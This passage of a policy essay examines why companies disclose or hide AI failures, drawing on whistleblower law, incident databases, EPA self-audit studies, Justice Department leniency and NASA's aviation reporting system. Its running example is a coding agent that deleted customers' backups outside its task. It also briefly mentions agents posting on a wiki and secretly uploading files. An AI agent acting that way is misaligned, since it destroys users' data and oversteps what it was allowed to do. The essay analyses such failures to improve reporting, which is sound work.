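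AI researchers also face legal risks that software security researchers now partly avoid. Testing whether a model will misbehave often means breaking its terms of service, and the developer can respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not clearly cover research into a model's behaviour, and it cannot stop a private lawsuit. According to Stanford CRFM, such barriers leave many flaws unreported. Under the proposed terms, a developer would promise in advance not to punish researchers who follow set rules. A government could establish this protection for every developer at once, but any company can already offer it by changing its own terms.

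Bug bounties pay researchers for finding flaws, as well as giving them permission to look. EverythingThreads (2026), an independent newsletter, reports that OpenAI launched a bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026. Bounties are a good way of finding flaws that staff have missed, but the company chooses which kinds of flaw qualify. Its terms can also require the researcher to keep quiet, in which case the company can fix its own product but no one else learns from the flaw.

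### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members. None of those five companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Several run or defend the systems that agents act on, and Hugging Face had just suffered the July attack.

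SAFE would take in reports of AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, then publish what they teach. Its deadlines, as Cybersecurity Dive describes them, are:

- 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure;
- four business days to report an incident to the exchange; and
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to exceptions such as security.

Participants would also have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event. These include the prompts, the agent's step-by-step record, its calls to other software, its identity and permissions, and any human approvals, according to *What the evidence list actually defines* by the agent company TinyFish. Reviewers would examine the model along with its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. The exchange could then publish tests and detection rules that any organisation could use. The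 Linux Foundation wants neutral governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

In the backup case, the evidence rule could matter more than the deadlines. Without the step-by-step record, nobody could discover that the agent deleted files because the disk was full. The 72-hour notice might not help the customers, because an agent can destroy a file without exposing it to anyone. The exchange's acceptance of the case depends on how the final text defines a security incident, but the announcement mentions "AI operational failures", which would cover it.

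TinyFish objects that the evidence list could determine which events count. If a small firm's agent keeps no detailed record, the firm's lost folder may never qualify as a documented incident. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* adds that SAFE does not protect reporters from enforcement. This is the more serious problem, because a customer or regulator could use a published account against the participant that filed it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) puts the coalition at more than 120 organisations. Supporting a draft takes little commitment, though, because they would take on the legal risk only when they filed reports.

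### Employees

Employees often know about a failure before anyone outside could. The two engineers who saw the coding agent delete files before launch could have warned customers three months early, but they would have risked their jobs. Some companies let employees report concerns internally. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report safety concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. But internal reports go back to the people who may have made the bad decision.

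California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people who work for or with a model provider report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers nationwide.

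| | California SB 53 | EU reporting tool and whistleblower law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees whose job covers the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone with a work connection to the provider | Employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act | A security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to address a substantial danger |
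| Recipient | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers who can act | AI Office | Federal officials, Congress, managers |
| Protection for telling the public | No | Only in limited cases, such as when officials fail to act | No |

The two engineers would gain little from any of these. Their job was to build a coding product, so they might not count as covered employees in California, and lost folders are far from a catastrophic risk. They could use the EU tool only if the company had broken the AI Act. Whistleblower law can correct a company that misleads a regulator, but it rarely leads to published findings, because even fully protected employees mostly report to officials, who may keep the reports confidential.

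### What a public database can show

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm and near harm involving AI, mostly news articles that volunteers submit and editors review. It was modelled on aviation databases, in the hope that developers would learn from each other's failures. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) tested how far the database serves that purpose. They downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted them by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one tagged response.

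Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved in incidents, hoping to obtain technical detail. The 48 incidents had 163 tagged responses, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others were company remarks to a journalist or regulator. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. In these statements, the companies promised to learn from their failures but did not explain what they had learned. No company appeared to have submitted a response directly to the database.

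Well-known companies were not especially forthcoming. Incidents in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents that drew a response. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those that drew a response, largely because victims and legislators reacted to anonymous deepfakes. Companies also seemed to respond more fully when they harmed an organisation than when they harmed individual users, though the evidence for this is tentative.

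These patterns are suggestive at best because they come from only 48 incidents. The database also depends on press reports, almost all in English, and journalists favour surprising or controversial stories. A few volunteers submit many of the articles. An increase in entries may therefore reflect more reporting rather than more harm, and 750 small firms could lose their backups without producing a single entry. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo on a national hub, public databases are better suited to public accountability than to government use.

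People can learn technical lessons from public documents when someone has properly investigated the incident. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk. The study drew on detailed reports published by official investigators. No such reports exist for most AI incidents.

### Attackers, selective reports and lawsuits

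Attackers can use a published jailbreak the same day. Software researchers reduce this risk by delaying publication until a fix is ready, but AI developers may need months to retrain a model and may never remove the weakness completely. Researchers should therefore warn all affected developers first, and can describe the kind of failure without publishing the exact prompt that causes it. With those precautions, the risk justifies delaying some findings but not keeping all of them secret, since some, such as a report that an agent secretly uploads files, give attackers little to copy.

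Selective publication is harder to prevent. A company that chooses which cases to publish can report curious failures in training and leave out the ones that cost customers money. Supporters reply that outsiders and employees will expose what the company omits, as the wiki researchers did. But the evidence of many failures exists only inside the company. Like the Forum, OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many cases staff flagged, how many went on each track, and how many it closed without a report and why.

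Companies also fear that the first to publish will look the least safe and attract lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer says incident reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replies that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on what the company did next. If the developer published the full-disk fault and repaired its agent promptly, it would have some evidence of care. A rival that read the report and left its own agent unchanged would find it much harder to claim in court that the deletions were a surprise.

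## What makes a company disclose: penalties, protection and competition

A company that considers only its own interests will disclose a failure when it expects disclosure to do it less harm than the risk that someone else exposes the failure. A government can raise that risk, as supporters of a legal duty to disclose want, or reduce the harm from disclosing, as supporters of a safe harbour want. The best evidence on which approach works better comes from American environmental law. Factories and other sites disclosed more of their own violations after inspections, and there is weaker evidence that immunity also increased disclosure. Neither approach does much about competition, which employees of self-driving-car companies describe as a main reason for keeping crash data private.

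### The developer's calculation

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has stopped the deletions, and its managers must decide whether to tell anyone. The dollar figures here are invented. Disclosure would cost the company $20 million in fines, legal fees, compensation and lost sales. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone else exposes the fault. In that case it would lose $120 million, because customers and courts would punish the concealment as well as the deletions. The expected cost of silence is 10% of $120 million, or $12 million, which is less than the cost of disclosure, so the company stays silent.

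In general, a company that only minimises its expected costs discloses a fault when $D < pL$, where $D$ is the cost of disclosing, $p$ is the chance that someone else exposes the fault, and $L$ is the loss if they do.

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $20m | 10% | $12m | Silence |
| Many more checks | $20m | 25% | $30m | Disclosure |
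| Generous safe harbour | $8m | 10% | $12m | Disclosure |
| A few more checks | $20m | 15% | $18m | Silence |
| Modest safe harbour | $16m | 10% | $12m | Silence |
| A few more checks and a modest safe harbour | $16m | 15% | $18m | Disclosure |

Either approach works if the government takes it far enough, and combining weaker versions of both can work even when neither would be enough alone. Heavier penalties would also work, but with a 10% chance of exposure, the loss would have to exceed $200 million.

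The company's calculation leaves out its rivals' customers. If four rivals sell agents with the same fault, and the lesson would save each rival's customers $15 million, disclosure is worth $60 million to those customers. It costs the company $8 million more than silence. Even if that whole $8 million were a loss to society, the net gain to society would be $52 million. The actual gain is larger, because fines go to the government and customers who leave buy from someone else.

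Managers have to guess how likely a fault is to be exposed, and for many AI faults they will guess low, because customers rarely see the whole pattern. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may also care little about exposure in three years.

The company must first decide whether to investigate at all. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of environmental self-audits, points out that discovering a problem may make a regulator more likely to learn of it, or at least that firms may believe so. Once two engineers have written a memo about the deletions, a court can demand the memo and either engineer could talk. Suppose a company that never investigates faces only a 5% chance of exposure, and would lose only $60 million if exposed because it can honestly plead ignorance. Its expected cost is $3 million, far below the cost of either disclosing or concealing a fault it knows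 about. It still has a commercial reason to investigate, since customers want a product that works. But a law that punishes concealment without requiring companies to monitor their products could discourage them from looking for faults, so that fewer are found.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed in 1981 that companies sometimes cannot gain by hiding bad news. Suppose five developers each know how many files their agents wrongly delete per million sessions, and the figures are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Customers know the range but not which figure belongs to which company. If no developer publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 20, for all five.

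The developers with 0 and 10 can do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers have 20, 30 or 40, and assume 30 for each of them. That gives the developer with 20 a reason to publish, which raises the assumed figure for the last two to 35. The developer with 30 then publishes too, and customers can work out that the only silent developer has the worst agent.

If markets always worked this way, a reporting law would be mostly unnecessary. The argument holds only if publishing costs nothing, companies cannot lie about their figures, and everyone knows that each company has a figure to publish. Customers must also notice when a company withholds its figure and draw the right conclusion.

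Ronald Dye dropped that last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which concerns managers and investors. When outsiders cannot tell whether a company has found anything, a silent company may have bad news or no news. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having measured its deletions. A silent company might never have measured, in which case customers' best guess is the overall average of 20, or it might have found 30 or 40 and kept quiet. Weighing these possibilities, customers assume about 24 deletions for any silent company. Developers that measured 20 or fewer still publish, but those that found 30 or 40 look better by saying nothing.

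Dye's version fits AI much better. A customer has little idea which failures a developer measures, so she cannot take its silence about deleted files as a sign of a problem. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its published research describes counting 20 kinds of misbehaviour in live ChatGPT traffic. If it stopped publishing one of those rates, outsiders would have good reason to suspect the rate had risen. A law could extend this pressure to other companies without much burden by requiring every developer to publish a list of the failures it monitors, even if the results stayed confidential.

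### A discount for confessing

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging those who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet. In the backup case, the government would set its fine so that disclosure cost the company just under $12 million in total. The company would then report, and the government would not have to spend money on catching it. The company would also have almost as much reason as before to prevent faults, because a fault would still cost it about $12 million.

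This partly answers critics who say that a safe harbour lets companies off. A discount need not weaken the incentive to take care if it is no larger than necessary to get companies to disclose. The $8 million version in the table is too generous by this standard, because it cuts the expected cost of a fault by a third.

The discount needed also depends on the chance of exposure. At 10%, the government must cut the cost of disclosure from $20 million to below $12 million. At 25%, the expected cost of silence is $30 million, so the company will report with no discount. The more often a government catches companies that stay silent, the less leniency it has to offer, so the choice between fear and protection is less stark than the two camps suggest.

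In the model, the penalty is a company's only cost of confessing, which is rarely true for an AI developer. If $13 million of the $20 million came from lost sales and help to competitors, disclosure would still cost more than silence even if the government waived every fine.

### Free-riding among rivals

An industry body avoids fines, but its members may have little reason to share. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing can make it cheaper for each firm to reach a given level of computer security, but that without some added incentive, each firm will try to benefit from the others' efforts and share nothing itself.

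Suppose each of the five developers has one lesson to share. Sharing it costs that developer $2 million in staff time and lost advantage, and is worth $1 million to each of the other four. If all five share, each receives $4 million in benefits at a cost of $2 million. But a developer that stays silent while the others share keeps the whole $4 million. Whatever the others do, each developer is $2 million better off staying silent, and if all five reason this way, nobody shares.

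If only contributors had access, as Kolt and colleagues and the national hub memo both propose, the silent company would lose the $4 million. It could still share something trivial to keep its access, so somebody has to judge whether a contribution is worth having. In a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, members may be able to do this themselves, because each can see what the other five have given and will deal with them again next month.

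### Factories that reported themselves

The Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a bargain much like the one Kaplow and Shavell describe. Since 1995, a company that finds a violation through its own audit can have its penalty reduced or waived. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious harm.

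*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The violations ranged from unlabelled hazardous materials to missing pollution controls.

All of these facilities had the same federal offer, so the offer alone can't explain why only some disclosed. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined whether enforcement made the difference. An earlier version of that study, *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had recently visited, if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

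The study also tested two protections that some states had added by statute. There was some evidence that immunity from penalties encouraged disclosure, but none that "audit privilege", which lets a company keep its audit documents out of court, did so.

These results favour fear of exposure as the explanation, though they are not conclusive. Inspectors choose which sites to visit, and the sites they visit most may have more to disclose. Not all research on the policy finds a link between inspections and disclosure. The result on privilege weakens the case that confidentiality alone will make companies candid. But it does not settle whether a bar on using reports as evidence would help, because the bar would protect only companies that report, while audit privilege protects companies even if they tell the agency nothing.

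In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied what happened after facilities reported themselves. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the two previous years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. They followed each group from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

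Accidental releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at facilities that had disclosed, relative to matched facilities that had not, or by 0.35 releases a year from an average of 1.7. Clean Air Act inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17%, even though the EPA had never promised fewer inspections and one of its former lawyers told the researchers that the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag".

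The gains came from facilities with clean records. Among those with no violations or enforcement action in the match year or the previous two, disclosers had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections than non-disclosers. Among facilities with a recent violation, the fall in releases was only 7%, which could have been chance, and inspections did not measurably change. In the published version (2011), Toffel and Short conclude that self-reports can reliably identify companies that police themselves well. The earlier results suggest that a regulator should also check a company's history before reducing scrutiny.

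The data on releases come from the facilities' own reports to a federal register, so some of the improvement might reflect what they chose to record. Companies that disclosed may also have been better run to begin with, in ways that the matching did not capture. Toffel and Short's study offers better evidence on whether a regulator can trust a company that has reported its own violations than on why the company reported them.

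*Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. The payoff calculation would predict this, because a company loses little by admitting to a missing label, and the agency's exclusion of serious harm removes much of the reward for admitting to anything worse. A similar scheme for AI could collect hundreds of reports of blocked deletions and miss the case in which engineers had seen the fault before launch.

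It could also attract fewer reports. An EPA inspector can walk round a chemical plant and see a leaking tank. California's SB 53 creates no inspectors, and a visitor to an AI company's offices would see nothing wrong. To put the same pressure on developers, a government would need access to their records or insiders willing to talk.

### Why self-driving companies keep crash data

Companies also withhold safety findings for some reasons unrelated to punishment. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of autonomous-driving companies who work with crash and near-crash records. They wanted to learn why companies rarely share these records, even though sharing could make every company's cars safer and the software for it already exists.

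One barrier to sharing was that a useful crash dataset reveals something about a company's machine-learning models and the systems around them, because engineers have selected and prepared the data to improve those models. Such a dataset also takes a great deal of work to produce. The interviewees described sharing it as politically difficult even between teams at the same company.

The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belongs to the company that pays for it, rather than as something that should be public. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that a lack of incentive limits sharing more than a lack of means does.

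Compulsory crash reports have not made up for the lack of voluntary sharing. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, companies share little beyond the legal minimum, which is often limited to facts such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. A rival could not reconstruct the crash from these facts, let alone correct the same weakness in its own car. The American state laws on frontier models are likely to produce similarly sparse reports, because they require a date and a short plain statement.

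Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The interviewees work with data, which may have led them to stress its value, and company lawyers might have talked more about liability. Even so, the findings are a serious problem for both sides of the debate over penalties and legal protection. A fine can force a company to hand over the minimum, and immunity can remove the fear of a fine, but neither makes the company willing to give a competitor something its engineers spent months building.

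Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies share information about a danger without revealing how they respond to it. Companies could describe crash-prone road scenes on a shared virtual platform without disclosing how their cars' models handle them. Universities could also hold data on the companies' behalf. The coding agent's developer could similarly give rivals a test computer with a full disk and a folder of old backups, so that they could check their own agents without learning how the developer trains its own. The test would leave out the cause, so it's less useful than a full explanation, but the developer gives up far less by sharing it.

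### Credit from prosecutors

American prosecutors already treat companies more leniently if they report their own crimes. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department announced a single department-wide policy for corporate criminal cases. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that companies reporting their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less. If they also cooperate fully, the department will not make them accept an outside monitor.

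According to Simpson Thacher's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Health Care Fraud Priorities And Self-Disclosure Considerations* (2026), a company that wants to avoid prosecution must report as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days if an employee has raised the matter internally. It must also cooperate and repair the damage, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. In health care, the Justice Department also offers people up-front awards of $10,000 to $30,000 if their tips lead to criminal charges. A hospital company that delays therefore risks losing leniency because an employee reports first. This matches the last row of the payoff table, where exposure is more likely and confessing is less damaging.

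A company may get some credit even if it reports late. In October 2026 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment whose Russian subsidiary had filled 11 orders from a weapons manufacturer. Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ's First "Near-Miss" NPA* (2026) reports a criminal penalty of about $976,000. "Near-miss" here means a disclosure that narrowly failed to qualify for the full discount. The department decided that the company had reported too late but rewarded its cooperation and corrective steps. The Treasury's sanctions office treated the same conduct as voluntarily disclosed but also as "egregious". Leniency towards late reports gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to come forward, but it also gives companies less reason to fear missing the deadline.

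In December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors assessing the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Under this guidance, detection that allows timely repair and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company can receive this credit even when its programme failed to prevent the misconduct.

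Under the guidance, prosecutors will also consider whether a company was wilfully blind, so managers who deliberately avoid learning what their agent does cannot count on ignorance as a defence. Prosecutors will ask what the AI had permission to do, which tools the company uses to track risks and how its leaders hear about incidents. A company that followed up its engineers' warning could answer these questions much better than one that told them to stop writing memos.

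The offer has little value for ordinary AI failures. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, and according to Smalley, it acknowledges that unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. The developer whose agent deleted backups has probably committed no crime, so prosecutors have no charge to drop. Credit from prosecutors would matter more if the developer's managers had lied to customers about the losses, or had known that an agent was breaking into other companies' computers and let it continue.

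The guidance, dated 3 December 2026, is too recent to have a track record with AI developers. The Extreme Networks case concerns export sanctions, and a company that makes a similar confession about an AI system cannot be sure of similar treatment. The department's AI task force may make decisions more predictable. According to National Law Review, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks them to, before they bring charges or settle an AI case.

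### Investors, insurers and government buyers

Securities law can make a listed company tell its investors about a failure. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gave companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. A fault that costs $20 million could be material to a small software company but would be negligible for Microsoft or Google. Private developers do not file these reports.

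Outside such rules, silence is usually lawful. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue over a company's silence under the main federal anti-fraud rule only when that silence makes something else the company said misleading. If the developer had told investors that its agent never touched files outside the project folder, it would have to correct that statement or risk a lawsuit. This encourages companies to be truthful about safety, but also to avoid specific promises.

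In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. These cases show that regulators can punish exaggeration, but they are not evidence that securities law leads companies to disclose safety findings, and neither company was a frontier developer.

An insurer can ask about failures privately before it sells cover. A company that conceals known deletions on its application may void its policy, and an insurer with several AI clients might notice the same fault at two of them. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to disclose. If a policy paid $90 million of the $120 million loss after exposure, silence would cost the developer an expected $3 million instead of $12 million. Insurers can prevent this by refusing to pay for faults that the company knew about and hid. Policies and claims are mostly confidential, so outsiders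 can seldom tell whether insurance has changed what an AI developer discloses. Lawyers expect the October guidance to influence insurance questionnaires, but their expectation doesn't show that it has.

Government buyers can require reporting more directly, by writing it into a contract. The US Defense Department already requires many of its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. An agency that bought the coding agent could demand notice of every deletion outside the agent's task, including blocked ones, which would cover far more than the state laws do. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows that a contractor has lied to the government to get paid can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. That would give the two engineers a much stronger reason to speak than any AI whistleblower law does.

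The duty would apply only to companies that want government business, and the agency would not have to share what it learned with anyone. As with insurance, most of the evidence on whether such clauses work would be in private files.

### Reputation after exposure

There is public evidence from OpenAI that reputation can motivate disclosure. The company promised its disclosure framework only after outside researchers had reported its agents' posts on the German wiki, although nobody had fined it. The case did not involve customers using a released product, but the incentive would be similar if it had.

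The sequence suggests that concern for reputation leads a company to disclose mainly once someone else has the evidence. Before that, OpenAI could reasonably expect to lose more by disclosing than by waiting. Dye's model predicts this, because customers could not blame it for not disclosing posts they did not know existed.

A buyer could apply some of that pressure earlier by asking each developer, before signing a contract, how many times its agent acted outside its task last year. The buyer would learn something even if a developer said it didn't measure this, or if one known to measure it refused to answer. A hospital group or bank could ask this without a new law, and a developer that gave a false figure would risk a claim for misrepresentation.

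## Aviation: what protected reporting achieved

American pilots who break a safety rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to NASA within ten days. This scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is the usual model for protected reporting of AI failures. It has collected more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and officials have corrected charts, runways and procedures because of them. Nobody has measured how many accidents the reports prevented. The scheme protects individuals, whereas most AI proposals would protect companies, and aviation regulators have found it harder to get candid reports from companies than from pilots.

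### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and went down to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. They were flying in good weather and could see the mountain, according to *Early Warning*, a paper on the history of confidential reporting. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such details to pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains.

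The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in April 1975. In an early circular, the FAA acknowledged that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement, and offered to waive some disciplinary action. Most aviation organisations still opposed the programme. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose contributors believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The programme ran for about a year "without result".

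The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its scientists already studied human error in the cockpit. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme after winning two changes, which kept individual airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. NASA began work on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project.

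This before-and-after comparison is some of the best evidence on why people report. The FAA had already offered a waiver, so the waiver alone cannot explain the increase. The most obvious difference was the custodian, the body that receives and holds the reports. But the organisations' support and firmer promises of anonymity came at about the same time, so NASA's independence may not explain the whole increase.

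### How NASA handles a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes one of his own reports. He had flown through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message telling him to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but another pilot could easily mishear the same words with an airliner nearby.

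NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a pilot's report. The pilot sends a form online or by post, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard that needs fixing, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they alert the organisation responsible without identifying the pilot.

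Analysts select some reports for fuller study. They combine reports of the same event, may call the pilot with questions, and classify the causes in standard terms. They remove everything that could identify the people involved and send back the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. NASA then destroys the original. If a court later ordered NASA to produce the pilot's report, NASA would have only an anonymous record. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management.

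The finished records go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA publishes instructive extracts in a monthly newsletter. A mechanic at a small airline can therefore read about a fault as easily as the head of safety at a large one. None of the AI channels operating in 2026 combines confidential reports with public lessons in this way.

Most reports receive only an initial reading. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) counts 11,992 reports and 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one alert for every 340 reports. According to InvestigateWest, only 20% of reports were fully processed when Linda Connell ran the system, and she said funding had been flat since 1997. A protected channel for AI would need funding to read reports as well as a law that encourages people to submit them.

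### What the waiver covers

The rules contain two separate protections. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA may not use a report, or anything it derives from one, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still learn of the same violation from a controller or another pilot. In that case it may record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

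- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The first condition can exclude conduct that was not deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals as well as investigating accidents, ruled that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court illustrated the distinction with two people who spill coffee. One turns suddenly and knocks over the cup, which is inadvertent. The other leaves the cup on the edge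 of a table, which is not inadvertent because she chose to put it there, even though she did not intend the spill.

The developer of the coding agent would probably fail this test. Its two engineers did not want customers to lose their backups, but they knew about the deletions before launch and accepted the risk. Many serious AI failures will involve a similar decision to release a product with a known weakness, so a safe harbour that copied the aviation wording might not protect the reports that other developers most need.

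Excluding accidents from protected reporting does much less damage in aviation than it would in AI. NASA tells people not to send it accident reports, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with names attached. The NTSB will investigate a crash whether or not the pilot admits a mistake. When an AI system injures someone, there is usually no such investigator, so the company's own disclosure may be the only good account of the cause.

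The original waiver was more generous. Under the 1976 rules, one report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had not filed. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity" because he thought it prevented proper enforcement. After protests from pilots and members of Congress, he settled for a narrower waiver.

The scheme grew despite its narrower terms. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, and NASA received 106,087 in 2023. People will evidently report in large numbers without complete immunity. But the growth is weak evidence of how generous a waiver needs to be, because air traffic also grew, online forms made filing easier, and some airlines now forward copies of their internal reports.

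### Repairs, and warnings that led nowhere

NASA can show that specific reports led to fixes. In the reporting program's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alerts and received 108 responses, and Billings counted 70 cases in which someone was taking action. A few years later, an alert about a runway that became dangerously slippery in the rain led a major airport to resurface it. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X after a report that pilots could mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The FAA corrected a chart that showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in the wrong direction.

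NASA also says reports were key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to question the captain and share work, and contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. These claims are plausible, but the effect of the reports is hard to separate from other influences. The FAA also had evidence from crash investigations when it wrote the cockpit rule, including a 1974 accident in which the crew had been chatting during the approach.

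NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In a report published in August 2026, a controller described a near collision on the approach to Teterboro airport, near New York, and wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA does not verify reports, so the controller may have exaggerated.

A much worse case was the collision of an Army helicopter with an airliner near Reagan National Airport, in Washington, on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The NTSB then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Pilots had also filed voluntary reports about helicopters there. Unlike in 1974, when the warning never left one airline, the FAA had access to this information, but it left the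 helicopter route open until after the crash.

### The programmes around NASA's

ASRS is one of several channels, and the others cover some of its weaknesses.

| Channel | Who reports | Who holds the information | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | NASA | The FAA waives penalties for qualifying mistakes |
| Airline safety action programmes | Airline employees | The airline and a joint committee | The FAA generally takes no action on accepted reports |
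| ASIAS | Airlines and other operators | MITRE, a nonprofit research company | Names removed; no use for enforcement |
| Voluntary disclosure | Airlines and manufacturers | FAA | The FAA may forgo a fine if the company fixes the violation |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Staff in listed roles must report; others may | The employer and the national authority | Limits on punishment by employers and the state |
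| Accident investigation | Operators must notify | NTSB | Courts cannot admit the NTSB's report in a damages lawsuit |

Every report to an airline's safety action programme goes to a committee with one representative each from the FAA, the airline and the union. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that all three must agree before the programme accepts a report. They then usually recommend a correction, such as extra training. An employee whose report they reject could face FAA enforcement. The airline learns about its own weaknesses much faster this way than it would from NASA's anonymous records, because the committee knows which flight and crew were involved.

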